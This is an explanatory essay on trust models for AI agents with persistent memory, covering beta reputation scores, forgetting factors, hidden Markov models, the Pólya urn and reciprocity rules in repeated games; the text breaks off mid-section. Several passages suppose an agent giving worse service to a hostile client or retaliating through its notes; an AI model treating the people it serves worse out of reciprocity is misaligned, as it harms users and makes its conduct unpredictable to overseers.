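# How to trust AI agents that remember: when past interactions change future behaviour

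## What an agent's memory holds and what a trust model assumes

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools that let it act, for instance by sending email, editing files or placing orders. An agent with memory also has stored material from earlier interactions, such as a conversation record or a file of notes, which software feeds back to the model when it acts. A trust model is a procedure for predicting how an agent will behave from records of its past conduct. Computer scientists have built trust models for software agents for more than twenty years, and most treat past conduct as a sample of a fixed pattern of behaviour. Memory puts that assumption in doubt because the interactions that produce the record also change the agent.

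Suppose two firms rent identical copies of a purchasing agent. One firm is patient, answering the agent's questions and correcting its mistakes calmly. The other is hostile, withholding information, disputing every order and threatening to switch supplier. After a month, the patient firm rates its copy 9 out of 10 and the hostile firm rates its copy 4. A third firm is considering renting the same agent and asks both for their opinion. Can it learn anything from either rating?

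The ratings could differ because the hostile client marks harshly or had harder orders. But the copies are also no longer identical. One has a month of notes about what its client likes, while the other has a month of notes about disputes, perhaps with a reminder to get every step confirmed in writing. If those notes make the second copy slower and more guarded, then the 4 accurately describes an agent that the hostile client helped to make. The third client would need to know which copy it will get, and whether it will behave more like the first client or the second.

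### How memory reaches the model

A language model on its own keeps nothing between one call and the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anything it has to go on about last Tuesday's order must therefore stand in its context window, the stretch of text that the model processes when it produces its next output. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts this formally: stored memory affects behaviour through the text that the system retrieves, and the weights stay as they were. (Some developers do retrain weights on an agent's experience. The term "memory state", meaning everything from past interactions that can reach the model at a given moment, leaves that out.)

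The simplest form of memory is the conversation record. Software places the earlier messages and tool results before the new request, so the partner's words reach the model verbatim. The record contains both old and new instructions, and the model has to work out which ones apply. When the record outgrows the context window, many systems replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide for teams that build agents, warns that a mistaken conclusion can remain in the summary after the material it was based on is gone. In the hostile client's copy, a quarrel over one invoice might be summarised as "client is difficult", with nothing left to check that against.

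Agents also write notes for themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, its programming agent, saves what it learns as it works about the user's role and preferences, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. It also saves feedback, including both corrections and approaches the user confirms. An index file lists these notes, and its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation. The agent opens the longer files only when it needs them. The notes are context, not enforced rules, so a saved correction makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

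Other stores are too large to load whole, so a search program picks out the entries that resemble the current task and passes only those to the model. Some products extract short facts from conversations and store them as a profile of the user. According to AAIF, a common error is to record a one-time choice, such as using Python for one prototype, as a lasting preference. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats with ChatGPT and rewrites the memory over time, without anyone asking it to remember anything.

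How far one partner's influence can spread depends on who shares the memory store. Claude Code keeps a separate memory directory for each project on each machine, so notes from one project stay out of others by default. When agents or users share a memory, others later retrieve and act on what one of them writes.

By December 2026, all this is ordinary consumer technology. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory serves hundreds of millions of users. It is also extending Dots, personal agents that learn a user's priorities and take on continuing duties, to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers worldwide and turning them on by default for Enterprise customers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2 December 2026). Claude Code writes its own notes by default in local sessions. Businesses are also getting shared memory stores, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their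 own and a collective memory*.

### The update in two lines

Two surveys of the field, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, and by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, give nearly the same formal picture. Simplified, it takes two lines:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid x_t, M_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, p_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (the request and whatever else the agent observes), $M_t$ is the memory state, and $\pi$ is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. The partner then responds with conduct $p_t$, such as paying, complaining or saying thank you. The update rule $U$ turns the old memory and the new events into the next memory state. Hu and colleagues split this update into two operations. The first forms new entries, and the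 second merges them with the old ones, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. They also add a retrieval step, since the model usually receives only a part of $M_t$, chosen to suit the input.

Putting the second line into the first gives the next action:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(a \mid x_{t+1}, U(M_t, x_t, a_t, p_t))$$

The agent's next action now depends partly on the partner's conduct $p_t$, even though $\pi$ has not changed. "Identical copies" of an agent share $\pi$ and a starting memory $M_0$, but their behaviour diverges as soon as their clients treat them differently and the difference enters memory. The agent's own past action $a_t$ also enters memory, so an agent may keep doing something because its record shows it doing so before.

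A memoryless agent can also react to a rude message, because the message is part of $x_t$. But a rude message from yesterday cannot affect how it treats a client today.

### What a trust model takes in and puts out

A trust model helps one party, the rater, predict or score the conduct of another, the rated agent. Its inputs are mostly direct experience, which is the rater's own record of dealings with the rated agent, and witness reports, which are third parties' accounts of how the agent treated them. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, add rules about roles (a government seller, say, might start with more trust) and references that the rated agent presents about itself. They expect these references to make the agent look better than it is, because it can pick the best ones. The model outputs a number, usually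 with a measure of how reliable that number is.

In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) are unusually open about the assumptions behind a trust score. In their model, each interaction either fulfils a contract or fails to. They assume that the rated agent has an "intrinsic probability" of keeping its obligations to a given partner. Trust is the rater's best estimate of that probability from the outcomes so far, in effect the share of successes with a correction for small samples. A rater with too little experience of its own to be confident asks witnesses and adds their counts of successes and failures to its own.

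A fixed probability makes the arithmetic easy. If every outcome is a draw from the same probability, the order of outcomes carries no information, and the model needs only the number of successes and the number of failures. An agent that fails twelve times and then succeeds eighteen times gets the same score as one whose eighteen successes came first. Witnesses' counts can be added too, provided that the agent behaves the same way towards everyone and the witnesses tell the truth. Teacy and colleagues state both conditions but concede that neither will hold in a broad range of situations, since an agent may, for instance, put more effort into a partner it values.

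Their remedy is to compare each witness's past reports with what the rater later saw for itself, and to give less weight to witnesses whose reports did not match. They note that a mismatch can occur because the witness is malicious or because the rated agents really did treat the witness differently, but the procedure discounts the witness in both cases. In the purchasing case, a calm third client would gradually learn to ignore the hostile client, although everything the hostile client reported was true. The calm client would then lose the useful information that this agent does badly under hostile treatment.

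Teacy and colleagues also say that assuming agents do not change over time is unsafe in many cases, but they leave the problem to future work. Their simulation could not have shown how much error the assumption causes, because each of its 101 providers had a fixed probability of success, set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They measured how close the estimates came to these probabilities. Huynh and colleagues let providers change and give recent ratings more weight, which helps a rater keep up with a change but does not identify its cause.

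After each transaction in the simulation, the consumer tells the provider what rating it gave, and the provider may store the rating to show to future customers. The simulated providers used stored ratings only as references. A language model that finds "rated 4 out of 10" in its notes processes those words along with everything else in its context window, so the rating could also change how it behaves.

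Assuming a fixed probability was reasonable for conventional web services, because how a client treats a service doesn't change its code. But the assumption has continued in work on language-model agents. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the beta reputation system, an older score based on counting successes, to agents that negotiate. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracks each agent's share of correct outcomes in each subject area.

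### History as evidence and history as cause

Past interactions can bear on an agent's future conduct in two ways. In the first, history as evidence, they inform the rater about a disposition the agent already had. If the purchasing agent was bad at customs forms before either client arrived, a month of botched forms reveals that. In the second, history as cause, the interactions change what the agent does later. The same month of records usually contains both, and a success count can't separate them.

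An experimenter can isolate the effect of an agent's history by changing the history and holding everything else fixed. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) compares agents that carry a summary of earlier games with agents that get the same prompt without a summary. The agents without a summary checked their partners' work far more often. The summary caused this difference, since the two groups were otherwise the same.

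An agent's history can change its behaviour in three ways that matter for a trust model. The agent may adapt to a partner's needs or preferences, as when it learns that a client wants quotes in euros. It may show reciprocity, serving a partner well or badly depending on how that partner treated it. Or its conduct may drift, changing gradually as memory accumulates, whether or not any partner intended it. Luo and colleagues cite research in which unrestricted memory growth made agents perform worse because errors spread through the store, which can happen even when a client treats the agent well.

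Adaptation, reciprocity and drift affect the third client differently. Adaptation to somebody else's preferences is mostly a nuisance that new instructions can correct. The effect of reciprocity depends largely on how the third client behaves. Drift stays in the memory whoever the new partner is, so the client gets it only if it takes over an old copy instead of starting with an empty one. In practice, the three can be hard to tell apart. A note like "confirm every step in writing with this client" could be sensible adaptation to a partner who disputes orders or a form of retaliation, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

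### Two games

Because real work is messy, researchers often study these effects in two simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect (act selfishly at the other's expense). The table below shows commonly used points, with the agent's points first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
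| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game changes the incentives, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, and then always defects. Both strategies need very little memory, since a player has to remember only the partner's last move for tit for tat, and only whether the partner has ever defected for grim trigger.

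This alone makes a simple score unreliable. Suppose the purchasing agent plays thirty rounds with each of two clients, a patient one who always cooperates and a hostile one who always defects. Whether it plays tit for tat or grim trigger, the agent cooperates in all 30 rounds with the patient client and in only one with the hostile client. Pooling the two reports gives 31 out of 60, or 52 per cent, which describes neither relationship. Now suppose a third client, who always cooperates, takes over the hostile client's copy of the agent, and its memory does not distinguish between partners. Despite their identical records, the two strategies now produce different behaviour. A tit-for-tat agent defects once and then cooperates for 29 rounds, while a grim-trigger agent defects in all 30.

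Language models rarely follow rules as clean as these. The length of the record can also matter, not just its content. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), some models cooperated most when they saw only a few past rounds.

The trust game gives the players different roles. An investor starts with, say, 10 points and sends some amount $x$ to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns any amount $y$ from 0 to $3x$. The investor ends with $10 - x + y$ points and the trustee with $3x - y$. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns half of the tripled 30, each ends with 15. But the trustee could keep all 30, and an investor who expects that will send nothing. The amount sent measures trust by a costly choice, which is how *Trust Between AI Agents* uses the word. The share returned measures whether the trust was deserved.

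When the players meet repeatedly, a trustee with memory can take the investor's past caution into account. An investor who sends 2 points as a test may get little back partly because it sent only 2, and may then record the trustee as unreliable.

### Four views of the problem

Researchers and developers could treat such an agent in four ways. First, they could keep the familiar single score but give old evidence less weight, so that the estimate follows the agent as it changes. Second, they could replace the score with an estimate of the agent's response rule, which is the probability of each action given what the agent and its partner did before. Third, they could treat the rating as one of the things that change the agent, and so consider a rating's effects as well as its accuracy. Fourth, they could set most of the history aside and test the agent as it is now, using a snapshot, a saved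 copy of its memory state that a tester can question without adding to it.

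## Discounting old evidence and continuing to score

When past interactions change an agent, the simplest response is to keep scoring it and give older results less weight. A client deciding whether to rent the purchasing agent wants to know how often it will get orders right. Whether the agent always had its success rate or picked it up from earlier clients doesn't affect that decision, so a count of successes is enough if it forecasts well. Counts are also easy to use, since they require no experiments and no theory of how the agent works.

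In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) treat trust as one agent's prediction that another will provide a good outcome. They state that the purpose of a trust model is to "distinguish good from bad agents", not to make agents behave well. They assume that the rated agent's conduct may be complex and may change, but that it doesn't depend on rewards or sanctions, and that the agent treats all its partners alike.

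### From counts to a score

The standard way to turn counts into a forecast comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Suppose an agent succeeds with some unknown probability $\theta$, and the rater starts out regarding every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given $\theta$, the probability of a particular record with $r$ successes and $s$ failures is $\theta^r(1-\theta)^s$. By Bayes' rule, the rater should now weight each value of $\theta$ in proportion to that quantity. The probability that the next interaction succeeds is the average of $\theta$ under those weights:

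$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{r+1}(1-\theta)^{s}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{s}\,d\theta} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

(The integral of $\theta^a(1-\theta)^b$ from 0 to 1 is $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, and nearly everything cancels.) The weights form a beta distribution, which gives the score its name. An agent with no record scores 1/2, and one with seven successes and one failure scores 8/10. Jøsang and Ismail also let a rater split one interaction between the two counts, so the patient client's 9 out of 10 could enter as 0.9 of a success and 0.1 of a failure.

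### Forgetting

Jøsang and Ismail knew that agents change, so they added a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The rater multiplies both counts by $\lambda$ before adding each new result:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + x, \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + (1-x)$$

where $x$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A result from $n$ interactions ago then has weight $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda = 1$ the rater forgets nothing, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the latest result counts. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the weights $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ add up to 10, so a rater never has more than ten interactions' worth of evidence, however long the record.

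Suppose an agent has succeeded 90 per cent of the time over 100 interactions, and its success rate then drops to 30 per cent. With $\lambda = 0.9$, its discounted counts just before the drop are about $r = 9$ and $s = 1$, for a score of 10/12, or 0.83. After $n$ further interactions the success count is on average $3 + 6 \times 0.9^n$, which gives a score of 0.63 after 5 interactions and 0.51 after 10. The table compares this with a plain count and with a sliding window, which here keeps the latest ten results at full weight and drops the rest.

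| Average score | Before the drop | 5 later | 10 later | 20 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Window of ten | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Forgetting is clearly better than a plain count here, but it adjusts slowly. Over the first ten interactions after the drop, a rater using the factor of 0.9 expects between six and seven successes and gets about three. The window catches up sooner but is noisier. Once the agent has settled at a 30 per cent success rate, chance alone gives the window's score a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with about 0.09 for the forgetting factor.

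With a smaller factor, the rater reacts faster but is more easily misled. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, describe an agent that succeeds five times and then fails once. A plain beta score falls to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, it falls to just under 0.5, as if the rater had learned almost nothing from the five successes.

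### When forgetting helps

To find out when forgetting does more good than harm, ElSalamouny and colleagues described the rated agent with a hidden Markov model, in which the agent is always in one of several states that the rater can't see. Each state has its own success probability, and the agent can change state between interactions, with fixed probabilities. They derived a formula for the expected squared error of the discounted score and applied it to an agent whose four states had success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

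When this agent was more likely to leave its current state than to stay in it, it was best to forget almost nothing. Its latest results described a state it had probably left already, so the long-run average was a better guide. Forgetting helped when the agent tended to stay in the same state, though for very stable agents the error depended heavily on the factor chosen. An agent that never changed state needed no forgetting. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that discounting is sensible only when changes of state are fairly rare, and they found no guidance in the literature on which factor to use.

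Wang and colleagues avoid having to choose a discount factor by treating the agent's past record as a witness. The rater relies on the record more when its prediction matches new outcomes and discounts it more heavily when it doesn't. The discount therefore adjusts to how changeable the agent is. In their simulations, the method gave accurate estimates even for agents that changed often.

A rater could also use a hidden Markov model directly as its trust model, as ElSalamouny and colleagues would prefer. Suppose the rater knows that an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time in a good state and 30 per cent of the time in a bad state, and that it switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. The rater starts with a 5 per cent probability that the agent is in its bad state. Two failures in a row raise that probability to 74 per cent, and the forecast for the next interaction drops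 to 0.47. The discounted beta score would still be 0.69 after the same failures. The hidden Markov model reacts faster because it uses the agent's states and switching probabilities, so a rater that has either wrong loses that advantage.

Change detection requires less knowledge in advance. Player and Griffiths (2018) use concept drift detection, a family of statistical tests for whether the process behind a stream of data has changed, to find and exclude past experiences that no longer represent an agent's behaviour. Experiences since the change keep their full weight. In the example above, if a rater correctly identified when the drop happened, then ten interactions after the drop it would score the agent on those ten results alone and get 0.33, compared with 0.51 using the forgetting factor. Change detection also addresses an objection raised by Lygizou and Kalles (2025) in *A biologically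 Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, that forgetting at a fixed rate fails when agents change at different speeds and times.

The best-known test of recency weighting used FIRE, a trust model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) ran on simulated markets in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*. FIRE averages ratings, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially with age. In the experiments, a rating lost half its weight after five rounds, and each consumer kept only its ten latest ratings of a provider. To make the market dynamic, Huynh and colleagues gave providers a set probability in each round of shifting their average performance by a random amount or switching to a different type. Lygizou and Kalles (2024), in *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems*, rebuilt this market and compared FIRE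 with a model in which providers judge their own competence. FIRE performed better than that model when providers switched type, but both did markedly worse than in a stable market.

In all these simulated markets, providers changed at random, and nothing a consumer did made a provider better or worse. Likewise, the switching probabilities in the hidden Markov model of ElSalamouny and colleagues don't depend on how anyone treats the agent. These studies are therefore good evidence about agents that change independently of their clients, but they have little bearing on an agent that changes because of the client it is working for.

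### Forgetting by the calendar

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* extends the idea to language-model agents that negotiate. A language model counts the events in the public transcript, and ordinary code applies the forgetting factor and computes the score.

Other schemes discount by elapsed time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* moves an agent's trust towards a neutral 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days:

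$$T_{\text{now}} = 0.5 + (T_{\text{last}} - 0.5)\times 2^{-d/30}$$

where $d$ is the number of days since the last update. An agent that scored 0.9 and then did nothing would stand at 0.7 after a month and 0.6 after two. A bad record fades in the same way, from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first month. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) uses a half-life of only three days, so a month-old rating keeps about a thousandth of its weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, takes a different view of silence. It leaves an inactive agent's score where it was and reduces the amount of evidence behind it, so the rater becomes less sure without becoming more pessimistic or optimistic.

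A half-life in days doesn't fit an agent with memory well. The agent's notes mostly stay the same while it is idle, but a busy agent can rewrite them in an afternoon. A half-life in interactions follows changes to memory more closely. Measuring in days still has one advantage, because developers occasionally replace the underlying model, and a count of interactions doesn't reflect that.

### The urn and the coin

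Besides the practical reasons for scoring, there is a mathematical argument for it that is stronger than it may first appear.

Put one white ball and one black ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another ball of the same colour. Then repeat. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after George Pólya. Let white stand for success. The first draw succeeds with probability 1/2, and if it does, the urn holds two white balls out of three, so the next draw succeeds with probability 2/3. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures there are $r+1$ white balls among $r+s+2$, and the probability of another success is

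$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This is the beta score again, but the situation is different. Jøsang and Ismail's formula describes something like a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, where each success is evidence about that bias. The urn has no fixed bias to discover, and each success makes the next one more likely. An agent could behave like the urn if every successful order left a worked example in its notes that helped with the next order.

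Any given sequence also has the same probability under both processes. In the urn, two successes followed by a failure have probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and a failure followed by two successes has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24 = \frac1{12}$. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, either sequence has probability $\int_0^1 \theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac1{12}$. In general, any sequence with $r$ successes and $s$ failures has probability $r!\,s!/(r+s+1)!$ under both processes. After three straight successes, the probability of a fourth is 4/5 under both.

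Therefore, no statistical test on a passive record, meaning one that the rater collects without intervening, can show whether such an agent's successes caused later successes or only revealed a talent for them. This is true however long the record is. A rater that only wants a forecast doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the answer is 4/5 either way. The beta score forecasts this changing agent perfectly, even though it assumes a fixed probability.

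Discounting old results would make the forecast worse for the urn as well as for the coin, because an early draw affects the urn's contents exactly as much as a late one. So the fact that an agent's history changes it is not in itself a reason to discount old evidence.

Information from outside the record can sometimes distinguish the two explanations. If two copies of an agent started out identical and the bias belongs to the model they share, they should succeed equally often on similar work, whereas two urns will usually diverge. But the purchasing agent's two clients gave it different orders, so even a wide gap between their copies' success rates could reflect that difference.

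### Where the forecast fails

The equivalence holds only as long as nobody interferes. Suppose someone erases the memory after three successes, which for the urn means removing the three added balls. The predicted chance of success returns to 1/2 for the urn but stays at 4/5 for the coin, which has no memory to erase. A third client that rents a fresh copy of the purchasing agent is in this position. Earlier clients' results are a good guide to the fresh copy if the agent resembles the coin and worthless if it resembles the urn, but the records look the same in both cases.

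A change in how the client treats the agent can make the forecast wrong in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 90 per cent of orders right for a patient client and 30 per cent for a hostile one. The patient client's record fits both an agent that does well with everyone and an agent that does well only with patient clients. If the client starts disputing every order, the first agent would still get 90 per cent right and the second would drop to 30 per cent. The client can't tell from the record which agent it has, because its treatment of the agent never varied.

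A defender of scoring can reply that discounting old evidence will correct the error. In the earlier example, the agent's drop from 90 to 30 per cent could have happened because a patient client turned hostile. The rater doesn't have to know why the agent got worse, because the new failures soon outweigh the old successes. This reply is fair when the client's treatment of the agent changes once and then stays the same. The client gets a dozen or so bad forecasts before the score becomes roughly accurate.

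Discounting old evidence doesn't work for an agent that treats its raters differently at the same time. If the patient and hostile clients take turns with one agent and their results are pooled in a single score, still with a factor of 0.9, the score settles into alternating between 0.57 just before the patient client orders and 0.60 just before the hostile one does. It is wrong by about 0.3 for both, and it is slightly higher for the client who will get worse service because the latest result always comes from the other client. Faster forgetting makes this worse: with a factor of 0.5, the patient client sees 0.5 and the hostile client 0.6. If the clients arrive in random order, a hidden Markov model can't do better than predicting about 0.6 for everyone, since the outcome depends on who is asking and the model doesn't include that. More data won't help either, because none of the evidence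 is out of date.

The obvious fix is to keep a separate score for each pair of rater and agent. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* does this by having each negotiator keep private evidence about each counterpart. FIRE does it partly, by giving a rater's own experience twice the weight of witness reports. Huynh and colleagues chose this weighting because providers in their simulated market served distant consumers less well, so even an honest witness could mislead a consumer in a different place. With separate scores and a factor of 0.9, the patient client's score settles at 0.83 and the hostile client's at 0.33, both close to the truth.

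Separate scores are probably the best version of this view. They may be all a client needs if it has a long relationship with an agent and doesn't intend to change its own behaviour, assuming that one client's dealings don't affect how the agent treats another. But they don't help a new client. The third client has no record of its own, so its private score is 1/2, and if it pools the other two clients' reports it gets about 0.6. The service it receives will be near 0.9 or near 0.3, depending on how the client behaves.

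The newcomer needs reports from clients like itself, whatever their date. In *Reputation assessment*, a review of the field, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues make the general point that an old interaction can be highly relevant if its context matches that of the upcoming one, while a recent interaction from a different context may be useless. They suggest that weighting by similarity of context could replace weighting by recency. A calm client would then rely more on the patient client's reports from last year than on the hostile client's from yesterday. To do that, it has to know how each witness treated the agent, which a rating alone doesn't show. Once it sorts results by treatment, it has begun to estimate the agent's response rule.

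## Estimating how the agent responds to treatment

The purchasing agent's success rate may differ from client to client, but a single rule may link how each client treats the agent to how the agent behaves. On the second view, a rater should estimate that rule instead of the success rate. The rule may stay the same even when every score changes. It would also let a new client predict the agent's behaviour, because a client with no history with the agent still knows how it plans to treat the agent.

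Most trust models can't represent such a rule because they don't record what the partner did. Nojoumian's *Rational Trust Modeling* (2017) defines a basic trust function whose inputs are the agent's previous trust value and whether it has just cooperated or defected. An extended version adds the time a seller has spent in the market, to discourage sellers from cheating and returning under a new name. Neither version includes the buyer's conduct. In *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, Hazard and Singh object to this omission in the models of Teacy and colleagues, Jøsang, and Huynh and colleagues. They think it is reasonable to assume fixed behaviour when a food company sells one brand to many anonymous customers, but often not when rational agents deal with a few partners they can identify.

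### Rules with one round of memory

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with a memory-one rule looks only at the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes, so the rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating:

$$\mathbf{p} = (p_{CC},\; p_{CD},\; p_{DC},\; p_{DD})$$

The first letter stands for the agent's own previous move and the second for its partner's. $p_{CD}$ is the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), because it depends only on the partner's previous move. Grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1).

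The probabilities can also lie between 0 and 1. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) defines generous tit for tat as $(1,\, 1-c/b,\, 1,\, 1-c/b)$, where a player who cooperates loses $c$ and its partner gains $b$. If $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, a player using this strategy cooperates with probability 2/3 after its partner defects.

Writing a rule this way separates reciprocity, which is how much an agent's conduct depends on its partner's previous move, from persistence, which is how much it depends on the agent's own previous move. The gap between $p_{CC}$ and $p_{CD}$ measures reciprocity because only the partner's move differs, and the gap between $p_{CC}$ and $p_{DC}$ measures persistence because only the agent's move differs. Tit for tat, for example, has full reciprocity and no persistence.

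### Two witnesses

An agent that plays tit for tat copies its partner's last move. Suppose two witnesses deal with it separately over many rounds, one always cooperating and the other cooperating at random in 30 per cent of rounds. The agent cooperates 100 per cent of the time with the first and 30 per cent with the second. A rater that averages their truthful reports gets 65 per cent, which is off by 35 points for each witness. A rater that uses the rule (1, 0, 1, 0) predicts both rates correctly, and predicts 80 per cent for a newcomer who plans to cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds.

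The same calculation works for any memory-one rule. If a partner cooperates at random with probability $q$, the agent's long-run cooperation rate $x$ satisfies

$$x = x\,[\,q\,p_{CC} + (1-q)\,p_{CD}\,] + (1-x)\,[\,q\,p_{DC} + (1-q)\,p_{DD}\,]$$

The first term covers rounds after the agent cooperated, and the second covers rounds after it defected. For tit for tat, the equation reduces to $x = q$. The table gives the rates for agents that cooperate in the first round.

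| Agent's long-run cooperation | Partner always cooperates | Partner cooperates 80% | Partner cooperates 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 100% | 80% | 30% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A witness report is therefore of little use unless the witness also reports its own moves, and even then totals aren't enough. If the witness and the agent each cooperated in 30 per cent of rounds, the agent could be playing tit for tat, or it could be ignoring its partner and cooperating at random 30 per cent of the time. The rater needs to know how the agent moved after each outcome. For a memory-one rule, this takes eight counts, the agent's cooperations and defections after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

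A rater can add these counts across witnesses who behaved quite differently, as long as the agent applies one rule to all of them. The rater can then apply Jøsang and Ismail's formula to each outcome separately. For example, if the agent cooperated six times and defected twice after outcome CD, the estimate of $p_{CD}$ is 7/10. The second view therefore still uses the beta score, but the rater keeps four scores instead of one.

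Getting accurate counts is harder. A hostile client has little reason to report its own hostility and may not see it as hostility. In ordinary work, cause and effect are also hard to separate, because clients often dispute orders that the agent got wrong. A run of difficult orders could cause both a dispute today and a mistake tomorrow, so the counts would show poor work following disputes even if the disputes had no effect on the agent.

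### Patience, competence and commitment

Some earlier models need fewer numbers because they assume a reason for the agent's conduct. Hazard and Singh treat the agent as a rational seller and rate it by its discount factor $\gamma$, which measures how much it values the future. A seller that is indifferent between $90 today and $100 tomorrow has a discount factor of 0.9 per day. A patient seller has more to lose from a damaged relationship, so it will keep costlier promises. Hazard and Singh prove that any single number that fits their definition of trustworthiness is equivalent to the discount factor, provided that agents are rational, their gains can be added and compared, and their trustworthiness is fairly stable.

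In their worked example, a seller offers an item for $5. A good one costs the seller $4 and a poor one $1, so cheating brings an extra $3 now. But a cheated buyer will warn three other customers, who each normally buy one good item per period. The seller would lose $3 of profit in every later period, which is worth $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ today. It delivers the good item if

$$\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ge 3, \qquad \text{that is, if } \gamma \ge \tfrac12$$

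Now suppose the buyer can warn only one customer. If the seller cheats, it loses only $1 per period, so it delivers only if $\gamma \ge 3/4$. A seller with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore serve the first buyer well and cheat the second. A success count would make this seller look erratic, even though its character hasn't changed.

Witness reports also combine differently here, since they don't have to agree for both to be useful. A buyer who received a good item in the first situation can report that $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. If another buyer reports that it is at most 7/8, a reader who trusts both knows that $\gamma$ is between 1/2 and 7/8. If every value in that range is equally likely, the best estimate is the midpoint, 11/16. However, each buyer must work out its bound from the seller's profit margins and the number of customers the buyer could warn.

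This requirement is hard to meet, and the method works only if the seller is the kind of agent the theory describes. Hazard and Singh concede that even a patient seller will cheat if it expects to get away with it. The method suits the purchasing agent even less, because a language model that does worse work after a month of disputes is probably not calculating its future profits. A discount factor inferred from its behaviour might therefore not predict anything else it does.

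Rating patience alone also doesn't distinguish an agent that is unwilling to keep a promise from one that is unable to. Smith and desJardins's *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* therefore uses separate numbers for competence and integrity. Competence is the probability that an agent succeeds in carrying out its chosen action. Integrity, also called commitment to reputation, is the agent's belief about how likely the game is to continue, and it works like a discount factor.

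They tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma using the points above, multiplied each round by a random amount so that the stakes were occasionally very high. Six types of player competed over 1,000 generations, and the more successful types had more descendants. Three types received correct estimates of competence and of one or both players' beliefs about the game's length. With an 80 per cent chance of another round and no failed actions, the types that took their own belief into account quickly eliminated all the others, including tit for tat. But when competence dropped to 80 per cent, tit for tat won easily.

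Smith and desJardins attribute this defeat to their players' assumption that anyone who suffered a defection would defect for the rest of the game. Grim trigger does this, but tit for tat and many other strategies forgive. The players had exact values for both parameters and still chose badly, because they were wrong about how their partners would respond. Knowing an agent's competence and commitment therefore doesn't remove the need to know its response rule.

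In their later paper, *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents*, Smith and desJardins (2009) have the player learn the values it was previously given. The player holds several competing hypotheses about its partner and weighs them against the partner's moves during the game. Smith and desJardins report that this player did well against fixed, classic and learning opponents.

### Trait profiles of language-model partners

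*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the same idea to language models. After each interaction, an agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and cites evidence for each rating. Four traits describe competence (such as reliability) and four describe warmth (such as trustworthiness). The agent then has this profile in its context when it plans its next action.

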